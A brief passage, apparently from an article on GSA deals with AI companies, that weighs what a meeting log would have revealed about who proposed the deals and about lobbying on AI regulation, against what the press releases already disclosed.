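A meeting log could have shown who first proposed these deals, and whether the companies discussed AI regulation with the same officials while negotiating the price. It would have added little about the terms, which GSA announced in press releases.
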